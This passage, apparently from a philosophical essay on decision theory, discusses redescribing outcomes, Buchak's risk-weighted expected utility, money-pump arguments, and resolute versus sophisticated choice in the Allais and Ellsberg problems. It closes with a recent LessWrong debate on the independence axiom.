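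Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" in Broome's rule could mean either consistent (the thin reading) or reasonable (the thick reading). On the thick reading, we have to ask whether the guest is right to care about manners here, and perhaps whether a society should have such manners at all. They recommend the thin reading, but it hardly limits anything. Somebody could consistently prefer winning money on a Tuesday to winning the same amount on a Wednesday, so Broome needs the thick reading if his rule is to exclude much.

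Schwarz objects to the thick reading. Suppose a woman prefers the left-hand of two identical tins of soup and will pay a penny extra for it. If rationality requires her to be indifferent, Broome and Gustafsson have to give both tins the same utility, so she fails to maximize expected utility when she pays the penny. Schwarz thinks she does exactly what her desire gives her reason to do, and that if anything is irrational, it is the desire rather than her choice.

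I think Schwarz is right, given that the theory was meant for judging consistency, not aims. Broome could reply that if she counts as consistent under the theory, everyone will. But she would still count as inconsistent if she wanted the left-hand tin, had no reason to avoid it, and picked the other one.

### The rules and the Allais chooser

Regret is unpleasant, so it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it. Broome's rule therefore lets us treat these as different outcomes. But the Allais chooser won't feel any regret if the ball is drawn after her death. The only difference left is in what might have happened, or in how likely she was to win. Broome's rule is useful here only if we already know whether it is rational to care about that difference.

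In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley consider Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once something has happened or failed to happen, you should be indifferent to how likely it was. They combine it with the Principal Principle, which says roughly that if you know the chance of something, your degree of belief in it should equal that chance. They prove that together these imply that the value of a chance is proportional to its size, which is the central idea of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Broome's rule therefore can't settle the dispute about Allais by itself, because the answer also depends on whether rationality requires Chance Neutrality. If it does, the rule forbids us to mention chances in the outcomes, and the Allais choices are irrational. If it doesn't, we can mention them and may be able to defend the choices.

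On Dreier's approach, we would ask the Allais chooser what she actually prefers. Baccelli and Mongin doubt this would help. She might say she avoided B because she would have regretted losing, but regret could affect her preferences in several ways. She also may not think of "nothing" as two outcomes.

Suppose she has drawn ball 11 and won nothing, but can't remember whether she chose B or D. We could ask her whether she hopes it was D. If she does, we have a reason to count losing on B and losing on D as different outcomes. We still wouldn't know how much worse it is to lose on B, and we saw earlier that the difference may have to be enormous. If she doesn't care, then by Dreier's rule "nothing" is the same outcome after either gamble, and she does violate the sure-thing principle.

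Pettit's rule gives much the same results, since the properties people want are usually their reasons for preferring things. The two rules give different results when outcomes have different advantages but are equally good overall, as when one holiday has better food and another has better weather. Pettit would treat the holidays as different outcomes and Dreier wouldn't, but this makes no difference to expected utility because both holidays have the same utility.

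Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule, but accept Broome's as a substitute when we can't ask people for their reasons. We don't have to ask the woman who turned down tea after being offered cocaine, for example, because her reason is obvious.

### Attaching utility to the gamble as well as the prize

Pettigrew has proposed a more systematic redescription for people who maximize Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. He counts the gamble that produced a prize as part of the outcome, so a million from gamble A and a million from gamble B are different outcomes.

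To calculate their utilities, he starts with the utility u of the prize when you get it for certain. He then multiplies this by a weight, which for a given prize in a given gamble is

[r(chance of at least this prize) − r(chance of a better prize)] / (chance of this prize).

These results for Allais's gambles use r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before (0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 2 for 5 million).

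| Gamble and prize | Chance | Utility if certain | Weight | New utility | Chance × new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, 5 million | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| B, 1 million | 0.89 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.9701 |
| B, nothing | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |
| C, 1 million | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D, 5 million | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

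The last column adds up to 0.9901 for B, which is B's risk-weighted expected utility. The same is true of the other gambles. Buchak multiplies the chance by the weight and treats the result as the importance of the prize, while Pettigrew multiplies the utility by the weight and leaves the chance unchanged. The product is the same either way, so anyone who obeys Buchak's axioms also maximizes expected utility with Pettigrew's utilities.

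Buchak had considered a similar method in her book and rejected it because it could give the same outcome two different utilities. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she uses a gamble with four prizes to illustrate the problem. Calculating the prizes' weights requires listing them from worst to best, but two of them have a utility of 5 and can go in either order. One of these two has a 0.2 chance, and its weight is 1.2 if it is listed first and 1 if it is listed second. Pettigrew avoids this by combining prizes of equal utility before he calculates the weight, which is then 1.1 for both. Buchak accepts that this answers her objection.

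His method also avoids the proliferation of beliefs and desires. Once we know a person's risk function and how much she values getting each prize for certain, we can work out the utility she assigns to getting any prize from any gamble. He can therefore use Buchak's representation theorem to show that her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of scale.

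### Buchak's case against the new utilities

Buchak calls redescriptions of this kind global because they change the outcomes of every gamble, not just of a few awkward ones. She thinks decision theory is about choosing means (acts) to one's ends (outcomes), so we should assign utilities to outcomes first and work out the value of acts from them. Describing an outcome as "five million from B" mixes the two by including the act in the outcome.

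Pettigrew replies that we sometimes have to mix them. He borrows a case from Bernard Williams, in which you can either shoot one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve people, including him. It isn't irrational to think that the prisoner's death would be worse if you caused it. To decide how much worse, you could start with how bad his death would be if somebody else caused it, then adjust for your part in it. Pettigrew thinks you can value £50 in the same way, by starting with the value of £50 for certain and adjusting for the risk you took to get it. On this view, people who put a value on plain "£50" are really valuing £50 for certain.

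This is a fair answer to the claim that outcomes may never include acts. But the adjustment for risk may not make as much sense as the adjustment for killing someone. In the table, 5 million from B has a utility of 0.20, while 1 million from B has 1.09. If these utilities measure what the chooser wants, then once she has chosen B she should hope that balls 1 to 10 don't come up.

Pettigrew's explanation is that a cautious person who wins the top prize knows she was lucky to get it, while one who wins a lower prize knows she had a good chance of doing at least that well. That might make the 5 million somewhat less welcome, but it's hard to believe anyone would prefer the smaller prize.

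Buchak's main objection is that the order of the outcomes depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we subtract 2 from the original utilities, so that they become −2, −1 and 0. This shouldn't matter, since a utility scale has no natural zero. But with the same weights, 5 million from B is now worth 0, 1 million from B is worth −1.09, and nothing from B is worth −3.98. The chooser's preferences between gambles haven't changed, but 5 million is now her favourite outcome of B. So we can't find even the order in which she ranks her outcomes from Pettigrew's utilities. Buchak calls them a "muddle" of two attitudes, how much she values the prizes and how much risk she will accept to get them.

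We can redescribe the outcomes without this defect. B has an ordinary expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted one of 0.9901, so we could say that its riskiness lowers its value to the chooser by 0.0999. If we subtract this amount from the utility of every prize in B, the utilities become −0.0999, 0.9001 and 1.9001, and the expected utility is again 0.9901. The larger prize is now better on every scale, because moving the zero point shifts all the numbers equally. Paul Weirich made a similar proposal in 1986, when he argued that the description of an outcome should include the risk of the gamble.

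Buchak's objection about means and ends still applies to this version. The version is also somewhat backwards, because we need her theory to work out how much the risk lowers utility. Expected utility matches her results only because we used those results to set the utilities.

### Is there a plain description to begin with?

Baccelli and Mongin have a different complaint about redescription, which none of the rules above addresses. They think that it usually stops too soon, and they make three general objections:

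- It is incomplete. Defenders often relabel only the outcomes that cause trouble, as when they add regret to one losing ball and forget the regret on the others.
- It is logically trivial. As we saw with the polite guest, the axiom survives only because it no longer applies. On the classic account of scientific explanation, no explanation could work this way.
- It is cut off from existing theory. Economists have built detailed theories of regret, disappointment and choice under social norms, but defenders of redescription seldom use them. They also tend to deal with one counterexample to one axiom at a time, although counterexamples often come in groups.

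As a remedy, they propose developing each redescription with those theories and seeing what survives. As we saw, this worked poorly for the Allais gambles and fairly well for Ellsberg's urn.

Schwarz replies that calling a mention of fairness or regret a "redescription" assumes that money or cake is the correct description. He thinks the dispute is mostly verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they define utility over material goods and hope that people maximize its expected value. This often fails because people also care about politeness, safety and fairness. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's goals and information, so their utility function is supposed to cover everything the person ultimately cares about.

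On this view, an outcome can be a complete possible world, including everything that would be true if the person acted in a certain way. Another option, from David Lewis, is to group the worlds that the person values equally into one outcome. Either way, the description includes everything that matters to her, so we don't have to invent new outcomes each time someone makes an odd choice.

Schwarz isn't much interested in the economists' special theories, because each allows for only a narrow range of goals. If he wanted to predict behaviour, he would keep expected utility and restrict the utility function, as Pettigrew does. Mongin and Baccelli think this would be hopelessly impractical for regret, and Schwarz grants that they may be right.

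Schwarz seems right that there is no neutral description. Savage's own outcomes included a saucer to wash, and someone who hated washing up would have had to include it. But describing outcomes as complete worlds makes two of our earlier problems worse. Two different acts never lead to exactly the same world, because the person has done something different in each, so the sure-thing principle almost never applies. And a world in which the person tossed a coin can't be the outcome of an act that doesn't involve tossing one, so nearly all of Savage's acts are impossible. Schwarz can accept this, because he mentions Jeffrey's theory as one way to define the values of outcomes. He defends the advice to maximize expected utility but doesn't claim to derive it from Savage's axioms.

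### Fitting the choices and giving the reasons

Even if we agree on the outcomes, and some pair of probability and utility functions fits a person's preferences, it doesn't follow that she has the beliefs and desires those functions describe. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare her to a cash machine, which we can represent as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before.

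In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old malt whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. A utility function for someone who disapproves of drink would fit what he did, but Jones doesn't disapprove of it, and by his own standards he has acted foolishly. So a representation theorem supports, at most, the conclusion that people should behave as if they were maximizing expected utility.

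To get further, we have to assume that the functions that fit a person's preferences are her real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either unsupported or uninteresting. As a psychological claim, it is about people who obey all the axioms. We have never met such people, and they might obey the axioms for reasons that have nothing to do with averaging utilities. If we instead make the assumption true by definition, we adopt the constructivist view that utilities merely summarize preferences, and the advice to maximize expected utility has no point.

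They also describe people who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say these people enjoy a bargain more when it is a large part of the price. But if utility includes every habit and passing temptation, they argue, it is only what remains of a preference after we subtract belief. They would rather start from ordinary ideas of belief and desire, and defend expected utility as we defend claims in ethics, by considering its advantages and disadvantages and testing it on examples.

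Schwarz accepts that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some possible person. He can still use his theory to criticize Jones, but only if there is a fact about what Jones wants apart from what Jones does. A realist about utility can say there is such a fact, but a constructivist can't, so for the constructivist unlimited redescription of outcomes leaves the theory empty.

Wedgwood doubts that even a realist can rely on preferences. In everyday English, to prefer something is either to like it more or to choose it. A rational person's likings often conflict. You might want to read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for its ideas, but dread its length and earnest prose. Choices depend on which options are available, as we saw with law and music. Some philosophers use "preference" in another sense, for a judgment that one thing is better than another. Judgments about which option has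 more expected goodness obey the axioms. But then, Wedgwood argues, we may as well say that a rational person maximizes expected goodness and stop talking about utility.

Wedgwood dismisses desires too quickly. You can weigh up a book's ideas and prose and want, on the whole, to read it, without judging that it would be better to read it. Such overall desires may not always obey the axioms, but he hasn't shown that nobody has them.

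If people have reasons that exist apart from their preferences, two people with the same preferences can have different reasons, and a redescription may be right about only one of them. Imagine two women who both choose A and D from Allais's gambles, and whose preferences fit Buchak's formula exactly. One of them hates having taken a risk. Even if she had chosen B and won 5 million, she would enjoy the money slightly less because she had come so close to getting nothing. A redescription that lowers the value of every prize to reflect the risk she took describes her well.

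The other woman would be delighted with the 5 million and wouldn't think about the risk again. She avoids B because, when she compares the gambles, she cares more about securing the first million than about a chance of four more. The same numbers fit her choices, but they include a penalty that she would never feel and doesn't believe in. Buchak's risk function comes closer to how she thinks.

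## Do people who break the axioms lose by their own standards?

Buchak's risk function may describe how the second woman reasons, but a defender of expected utility can reply that she reasons badly. To show this without judging her aims, defenders look for a money pump, which is a series of choices in which her own preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. She must know the whole series in advance, because her loss would prove little if someone had hidden the later choices from her.

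### Three contracts on the dean's desk

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a university offers you a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). It also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more prestigious post pays only a little less. But you prefer C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The dean lets you swap A for C if you pay him $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for another $20. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same swaps again.

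You could avoid this by looking ahead. If you know there will be three offers, you can work backward from the last one, which decision theorists call backward induction. You would accept the last offer, so if you accepted the second, you would end up with A and $60 less. You would rather have C, so you refuse the second offer and the trading stops. You have paid $20 for a contract you prefer to your old one, which is no loss.

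Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. You hold A, and you know that the dean will make these offers in order until you accept one:

1. Pay $20 and leave with A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

If you refuse all three, you keep A and pay nothing. But you would accept the third offer, because you prefer C to A. So at the second offer you are choosing between B and C, and you would take B. That means that at the first offer you are choosing between B and A with $20 less. As long as you would give up $20 to have A instead of B, you pay $20 for a contract you already had, even though you foresaw every step.

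Gustafsson accepts that paying was sensible, since you couldn't make your later self refuse C, but he criticizes the preferences that made it sensible. He also thinks it doesn't matter that no dean is likely to do this, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to meet. That seems right if we are asking whether your preferences are consistent, rather than how much they will cost you.

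The same method works for longer cycles. It works on a self-torturer who prefers each setting on the dial to the one below it but prefers the bottom setting to the top one, if somebody could offer him the settings in the right order. The exploiter can also raise the price by adding more offers at the start, and in one version you pay over a million dollars for what you already had.

### Giving up a raise

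The woman who can't rank law and music has no cycle of preferences, so the dean's offers won't work on her. But suppose she holds the law job with a raise of £1,000 a year. Someone offers her the music job in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer either. He then offers her the law job without the raise in exchange for the music job, and she accepts for the same reason. She has lost £1,000 a year, though she never swapped a job for one she liked less.

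This pump doesn't force her to lose, because she was equally free to refuse either trade. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have both defended a policy that protects her, which is never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid law job, she refuses the worse-paid one and stays a musician. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the worse-paid law job to music.

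Gustafsson has an answer to policies of this kind. He first argues that the woman's mistake was the first trade. It exposed her to the risk of ending up with the worse-paid law job, and it couldn't bring her anything she preferred to the better-paid one. She should therefore have kept what she had as a precaution. He then designs a pump for people who take this precaution. Suppose the woman holds an ordinary law job and knows that these offers will come in order until she accepts one:

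1. Pay £10 and keep law.
2. Pay £20 and keep law.
3. Swap law for music.
4. Swap law for music and pay £10.

At the fourth offer she might do either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying £10 for music she could have had for free, and can't lead to anything she prefers to free music, so as a precaution she would accept. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between free music and law with £20 less, and again she might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying £20 instead of £10, and can't lead to anything she prefers to law with £10 less. So as a precaution she accepts the first offer, and pays £10 to keep a job she could have kept for nothing.

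Thornley and Petersen's policy blocks this pump too. She won't pay £10 for music if she has turned it down for free, or £20 for law if she has refused to pay £10 for it. She can therefore refuse the first offer, knowing that she will end up with law or music without paying.

Gustafsson objects that free music is no longer available by the fourth offer. Turning it down is now a sunk cost, and she doesn't prefer law to music with £10 less, so it's hard to see why accepting would be irrational.

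But this shows only that she may accept, not that she must. If she habitually refuses such offers and knows it, refusing the third one puts her at no risk. Gustafsson thinks she needs the precaution even if she is certain what she will do later, because what is rational now can't depend on what she will later choose. But she is already certain now, and he allows that a person's expectations can affect what it is rational for her to do. The pump against incomplete preferences therefore seems much weaker than the pump against cycles.

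### Changing your mind after the draw

The Allais chooser can't use the same policy, because she has a definite preference at every stage. Suppose she draws one of the urn's 100 numbered balls. If she draws a number from 12 to 100, she gets a million dollars. If she draws a number from 1 to 11, she chooses between a million dollars and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing gamble A, and planning to take the 10/11 chance amounts to choosing B.

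Let her follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before (0, 1 and 2). At the start, she prefers the safe plan, worth 1, to the risky one, worth 0.9901. But if she draws one of balls 1 to 11, the million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth

(10/11)² × 2 = 1.653.

She now prefers the gamble. What happens next depends on how she deals with the conflict.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. She sets out to take the million, then changes her mind and gambles, so she ends up following the plan she rejected at the start.

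A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will gamble, and treats the safe plan as unavailable. If nobody offers her anything else, she does no better than the naive chooser. But because she foresees the gamble, she would pay to have the choice taken away, and this exposes her to a money pump. If every dollar of the first million matters equally to her, she would pay up to $9,900, which is the 0.0099 difference between the two plans in dollars. If she pays $5,000, she gets $995,000 for certain, although she could have had a million for certain by taking it when the choice came.

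A resolute chooser makes the safe plan and sticks to it. Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

| Chooser | Plan | If she draws one of balls 1–11 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | take the million | she gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, no way to bind herself | gamble | she gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, pays to bind herself | remove the choice | she gets the million | 1 minus the fee |
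| Resolute | take the million | she takes the million | 1 |

### Paying not to know

With a small change to the story, the same conflict can make the woman refuse free information. She must choose between gambles A and B, and somebody who has seen the ball offers to tell her first whether it is one of balls 1 to 11. If she refuses to listen, she chooses A, which is worth 1. If she listens and hears that it is, she will choose B. If she hears that it isn't, both gambles pay a million. Listening therefore gives her the same prospect as B, worth 0.9901. A sophisticated chooser would pay up to $9,900 not to hear. A resolute chooser can listen and still choose A.

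The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen to someone who maximizes expected utility and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, as long as the information is free. Whatever she learns, the act that then looks best is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without the information. Her expected utility before learning is the average of her expected utilities after learning, weighted by the probability of each piece of news, so the chance to learn can't lower it. Buchak's rule doesn't average values in this way. The woman would value her position at 1 after one piece of news and at 1.653 after the other, which gives a weighted average of 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.653 = 1.072. But before she hears anything, she values the same plan at only 0.9901.

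Refusing free information is sometimes sensible. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, says he would rather not know whose essay he is grading, because he might give too much weight to the student's earlier marks. Good's theorem assumes that you are certain you will respond to evidence correctly. Neth argues that people without this certainty can reasonably avoid information, and can even reasonably make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss.

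If he is right, a sure loss doesn't by itself prove that someone is irrational. But his explanation doesn't fit the Allais chooser. She knows she will handle the evidence perfectly. She wants to prevent a choice she will make by applying her present attitude to risk to the facts as she then finds them.

### The swaps that change nothing

The trouble extends beyond Buchak's formula. Gustafsson describes another pump that works on anyone who prefers A to B and D to C, whatever her reasons. She gets gamble C if a coin lands heads and gamble B if it lands tails. After the toss, she can pay $2 to swap C for D, or B for A. She will pay either way if each preference is worth at least $2 to her.

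| Before any swap | After the swap | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| | D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Before the toss, she can see that the swaps would leave her with the same odds and $2 less. So if someone offers at that point to cancel the swaps for $1, she accepts. She has then paid a dollar for something she could have kept by refusing every offer.

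It works on Ellsberg's urn as well. Suppose someone gets the bet on black if a coin lands heads, and the bet on red or yellow if it lands tails. Each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so her chance is one half. After heads she will pay to swap "black" for "red", and after tails she will pay to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", because she prefers known odds. But each colour still wins on exactly one side of the coin after the swaps, so her chance is still one half.

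This argument is impressive because it works even if she rejects independence and the sure-thing principle. She only has to prefer the same odds with $1 less to the same odds with $2 less, which even the most cautious person would do. The argument also depends on the assumption that after the toss she will choose as if there had been no toss.

### Ignoring the branches that are gone

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned this assumption into a general argument for expected utility. Hammond (2024), in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, restates it. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events that a person may face, in order. His argument places two requirements on how she behaves in any finite tree:

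- The lottery she ends up with depends only on which lotteries the tree makes available, not on the order of its choices and chance events.
- At any later point in the tree, she behaves as she would if the tree began there.

Independence follows from the two requirements. Suppose she would choose lottery X over lottery Y. In one tree, she has a chance p of reaching a choice between X and Y, and otherwise gets Z. By the second requirement, she takes X if she reaches the choice, so the tree gives her pX + (1 − p)Z. In another tree, she chooses straight away between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. Both trees offer the same lotteries, so by the first requirement she must choose pX + (1 − p)Z here too.

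Hammond proves that the two requirements also give her a complete and transitive ranking. If we add continuity, she maximizes expected utility. Without continuity, he notes, she could have absolute priorities, like the doctor who won't risk a death to cure any number of headaches.

Gustafsson doesn't have a full money pump against the doctor either. He points out that she would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny the risk. That may be extravagant, but she doesn't lose by her own standards, because she gets a lower risk of the outcome she most wants to avoid.

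The Allais chooser has to break one of the two requirements. The naive and sophisticated versions of her break the first, because they choose A when they decide before the draw and end up with B when they decide after it. The resolute version breaks the second, because she takes a million that she would turn down if she faced that choice on its own.

Most critics reject the second requirement. Hammond builds it into his account of behaviour by specifying what someone does at a later point "without reference to previous intentions or plans", so her actions can't conflict with her plans. But people who break independence often do so because they think the value of a chance depends on what else could have happened. They might well still think so after learning that it didn't happen.

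So the argument comes close to assuming what it should prove, but it doesn't quite do so, because someone can care about the whole gamble before the draw and still think that only the remaining possibilities matter afterwards. The sophisticated chooser thinks this, and the argument shows what she loses by it.

Whether the resolute chooser can do better depends on her reason for looking back. The mother who tossed a coin for the treat had a good reason, because the chance Ben had lost still made it fair to give the treat to Abbie. The Allais chooser's reason is weaker. At the start, gambling gave her a 10% chance of 5 million, and her rule gave that chance a weight of only 1%. Once she has drawn one of balls 1 to 11, gambling would probably win her the 5 million, but her plan requires her to turn the gamble down because that prize was unlikely at the start.

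### What the resolute chooser is doing

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice looks attractive only until we ask how it works. He goes through several possibilities, and we can apply four of them to the woman who has drawn one of balls 1 to 11:

- She still prefers the gamble but takes the million. Then she is acting against her own preference, although her preferences were supposed to include everything she cares about.
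- Making the plan changed her preference, so that she now prefers the million. Then she has escaped the pump by giving up the preferences that made her vulnerable to it, which is what the argument told her to do.
- Making the plan left her unable to gamble. Then she faces a different problem with fewer options, and somebody could charge her for this way of removing them.
- She cares about keeping to her plan. Then the outcomes should mention it. But Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have lapsed.

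A resolute chooser will deny that her reasons have lapsed. She ranks whole plans, and when she says "I prefer the gamble", she means that she would rank it higher if the remaining options were the only ones she had ever faced. On this view, she doesn't act against her preference when she takes the million as part of her plan. I think this position is coherent, but it means that we can't learn what she prefers by watching her choose between two options unless we also know how she came to have them.

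Resolute choice helps the professor with the three contracts much less than it helps the Allais chooser. The professor could save $20 by deciding to keep A whatever the dean offers. But she prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so whichever contract she plans to end up with, she would prefer a plan that gets her another. The Allais chooser can say which plan she is sticking to and why she thought it was the best. The money pump doesn't have to be the only argument against cyclic preferences, because they fail to guide the professor even when nobody is trying to take her money.

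### Choosing one's own attitude to risk

Two recent objections are similar but don't involve an exploiter. The philosopher Brian Weatherson appeals to a "single choice principle" for problems where a person has only one real choice to make. If it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching that choice, it must be rational to do X when the time comes. The woman's only real choice comes after the draw. Under Buchak's rule, she should decide in advance to take the million, but after the draw she should gamble. Weatherson argues that only the risk function r(p) = p, which gives ordinary expected utility, avoids such conflicts.

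Weatherson grants that breaking the principle doesn't lead to a sure loss. He thinks that "what should I do if this happens?" and "this has happened, so what should I do?" are the same question. A resolute chooser will say that the first question concerns a whole gamble and the second only a part of it, so her dispute with him is much the same as her dispute with Hammond.

The other argument is harder for her to avoid. A decision theory can advise you not only on a single choice but also on how to make whatever choices may come up. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, show that theories sensitive to risk sometimes undermine themselves. When you are unsure which decisions you will face, such a theory can recommend an option in each decision, yet reject the strategy of choosing those options. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, had already found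 that many rivals of expected utility don't recommend themselves, and argued that this counts against them.

When the woman draws from the urn, she has an 89% chance of receiving a million and an 11% chance of having to choose. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², she should gamble if she has to choose. But before the draw, under the same rule, the plan to gamble has a value of 0.9901 and the plan to take the million has a value of 1. If she could pick in advance the risk function she will use after the draw, she would want one that makes 2 × r(10/11) less than 1, such as r(p) = p⁸, which is far more cautious than her own.

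An expected utility maximizer never has this problem, as long as her choice of strategy affects only what she picks. A strategy's value is the average value of its picks, so picking the best option each time is also the best strategy.

The theory's defenders could answer that people should apply the rule only once, to complete strategies, and then carry out the best one. This makes the advice consistent but turns the theory into one of resolute choice. Someone who prefers to compare only the options in front of her can't use this defence, and she is choosing badly by her own rule.

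A simpler example involves no change of mind. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) imagines two bookmakers taking bets on a match played by the tennis player Paolini. One offers you a £1 bet that pays £3 if she wins, and the other offers you a £1 bet that pays £3 if she loses. Suppose you think she has an even chance of winning, value every pound equally and use r(p) = p². Considered alone, each bet is worth −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25, so you refuse both, although together they would have earned you £1 for certain.

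You can avoid this mistake by considering the two bets together, which is harder for the sophisticated chooser to do with the urn. The mistake also isn't a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, since you haven't paid anyone. He has a good reason for not treating every missed gain as a sign of irrationality. Someone might offer you a little more money again and again without end, but make you pay if you never stop accepting. Wherever you stop, you would have done better to stop later, so even a perfectly sensible person has to miss a sure gain.

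### The parallel postulate of decision theory?

A recent post, *On The Independence Axiom*, has reopened the debate on LessWrong, a forum where many writers think that any sufficiently rational agent, human or AI, must maximize expected utility. The post argues that we can drop independence, because a resolute person can avoid money pumps without satisfying the requirements from which Hammond derives it. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other axioms, until some of them dropped it and found other consistent geometries.

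This is logically correct. The post originally included the claim that sophisticated choosers are safe as well, but this was corrected in a later note after Thornley objected that they can end up paying for what they could have had for free, as our Allais chooser did. Thornley also complained that the post has no answer to Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. Resolute people do keep their money, but that doesn't show that being resolute is rational.

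The post is partly a reply to Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). Fallenstein imagines a perfect planner that chooses once, from all possible tables listing what to do in every situation. This planner has no later choices to regret, so money pumps are irrelevant. Fallenstein instead defends independence by analogy with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it as it was, you should already think it more likely than you do. Likewise, if one piece of news would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, you should already like the plan better.

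The Allais chooser breaks this rule. If she learned that the ball was one of 1 to 11, she would prefer the risky plan, and if she learned that it wasn't, she would be indifferent, yet she now prefers the safe plan. The analogy can't settle whether she is wrong, because probabilities have to average out over possible news by definition, and the question is whether the values of plans have to as well. A planner that chooses a table once and for all could rank the tables by Buchak's rule without contradicting itself.

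A 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant supports the argument in *On The Independence Axiom*. He wrote that the arguments for utility all seem to assume that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you would have observed something else. He considers this a mistake. An "updateless" agent picks the policy that is best as judged before it observes anything, then follows it. In the urn example, that means taking the million.

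The post also offers a weaker example of a resolute chooser who breaks independence, an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of her wealth. When each bet multiplies her wealth by some factor, maximizing growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth, as the post says. The logarithm is a utility function, so she satisfies independence in that setting. The post's defense is that she would use a different function if her gains were added instead of multiplied. But independence concerns lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes, and a dollar she can reinvest is a different outcome from one she can't.

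Resolute choosers also have to decide how much of their lives a plan should cover. Bob, who values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p², turned down a coin flip on which he would lose $100 or gain $110. Suppose he expects 200 such offers over his lifetime. Accepting them all would gain him $1,000 on average, and Buchak's rule values that plan at about $160, because most of the wins and losses cancel out. So if he makes one plan for his whole life, he should accept every flip, as an expected utility maximizer with his utilities would, but if he makes a new plan each morning, he should refuse them all. His attitude to risk doesn't determine which kind of plan he should make, and the choice matters much more for everyday gambles than for a single chance at a million dollars.
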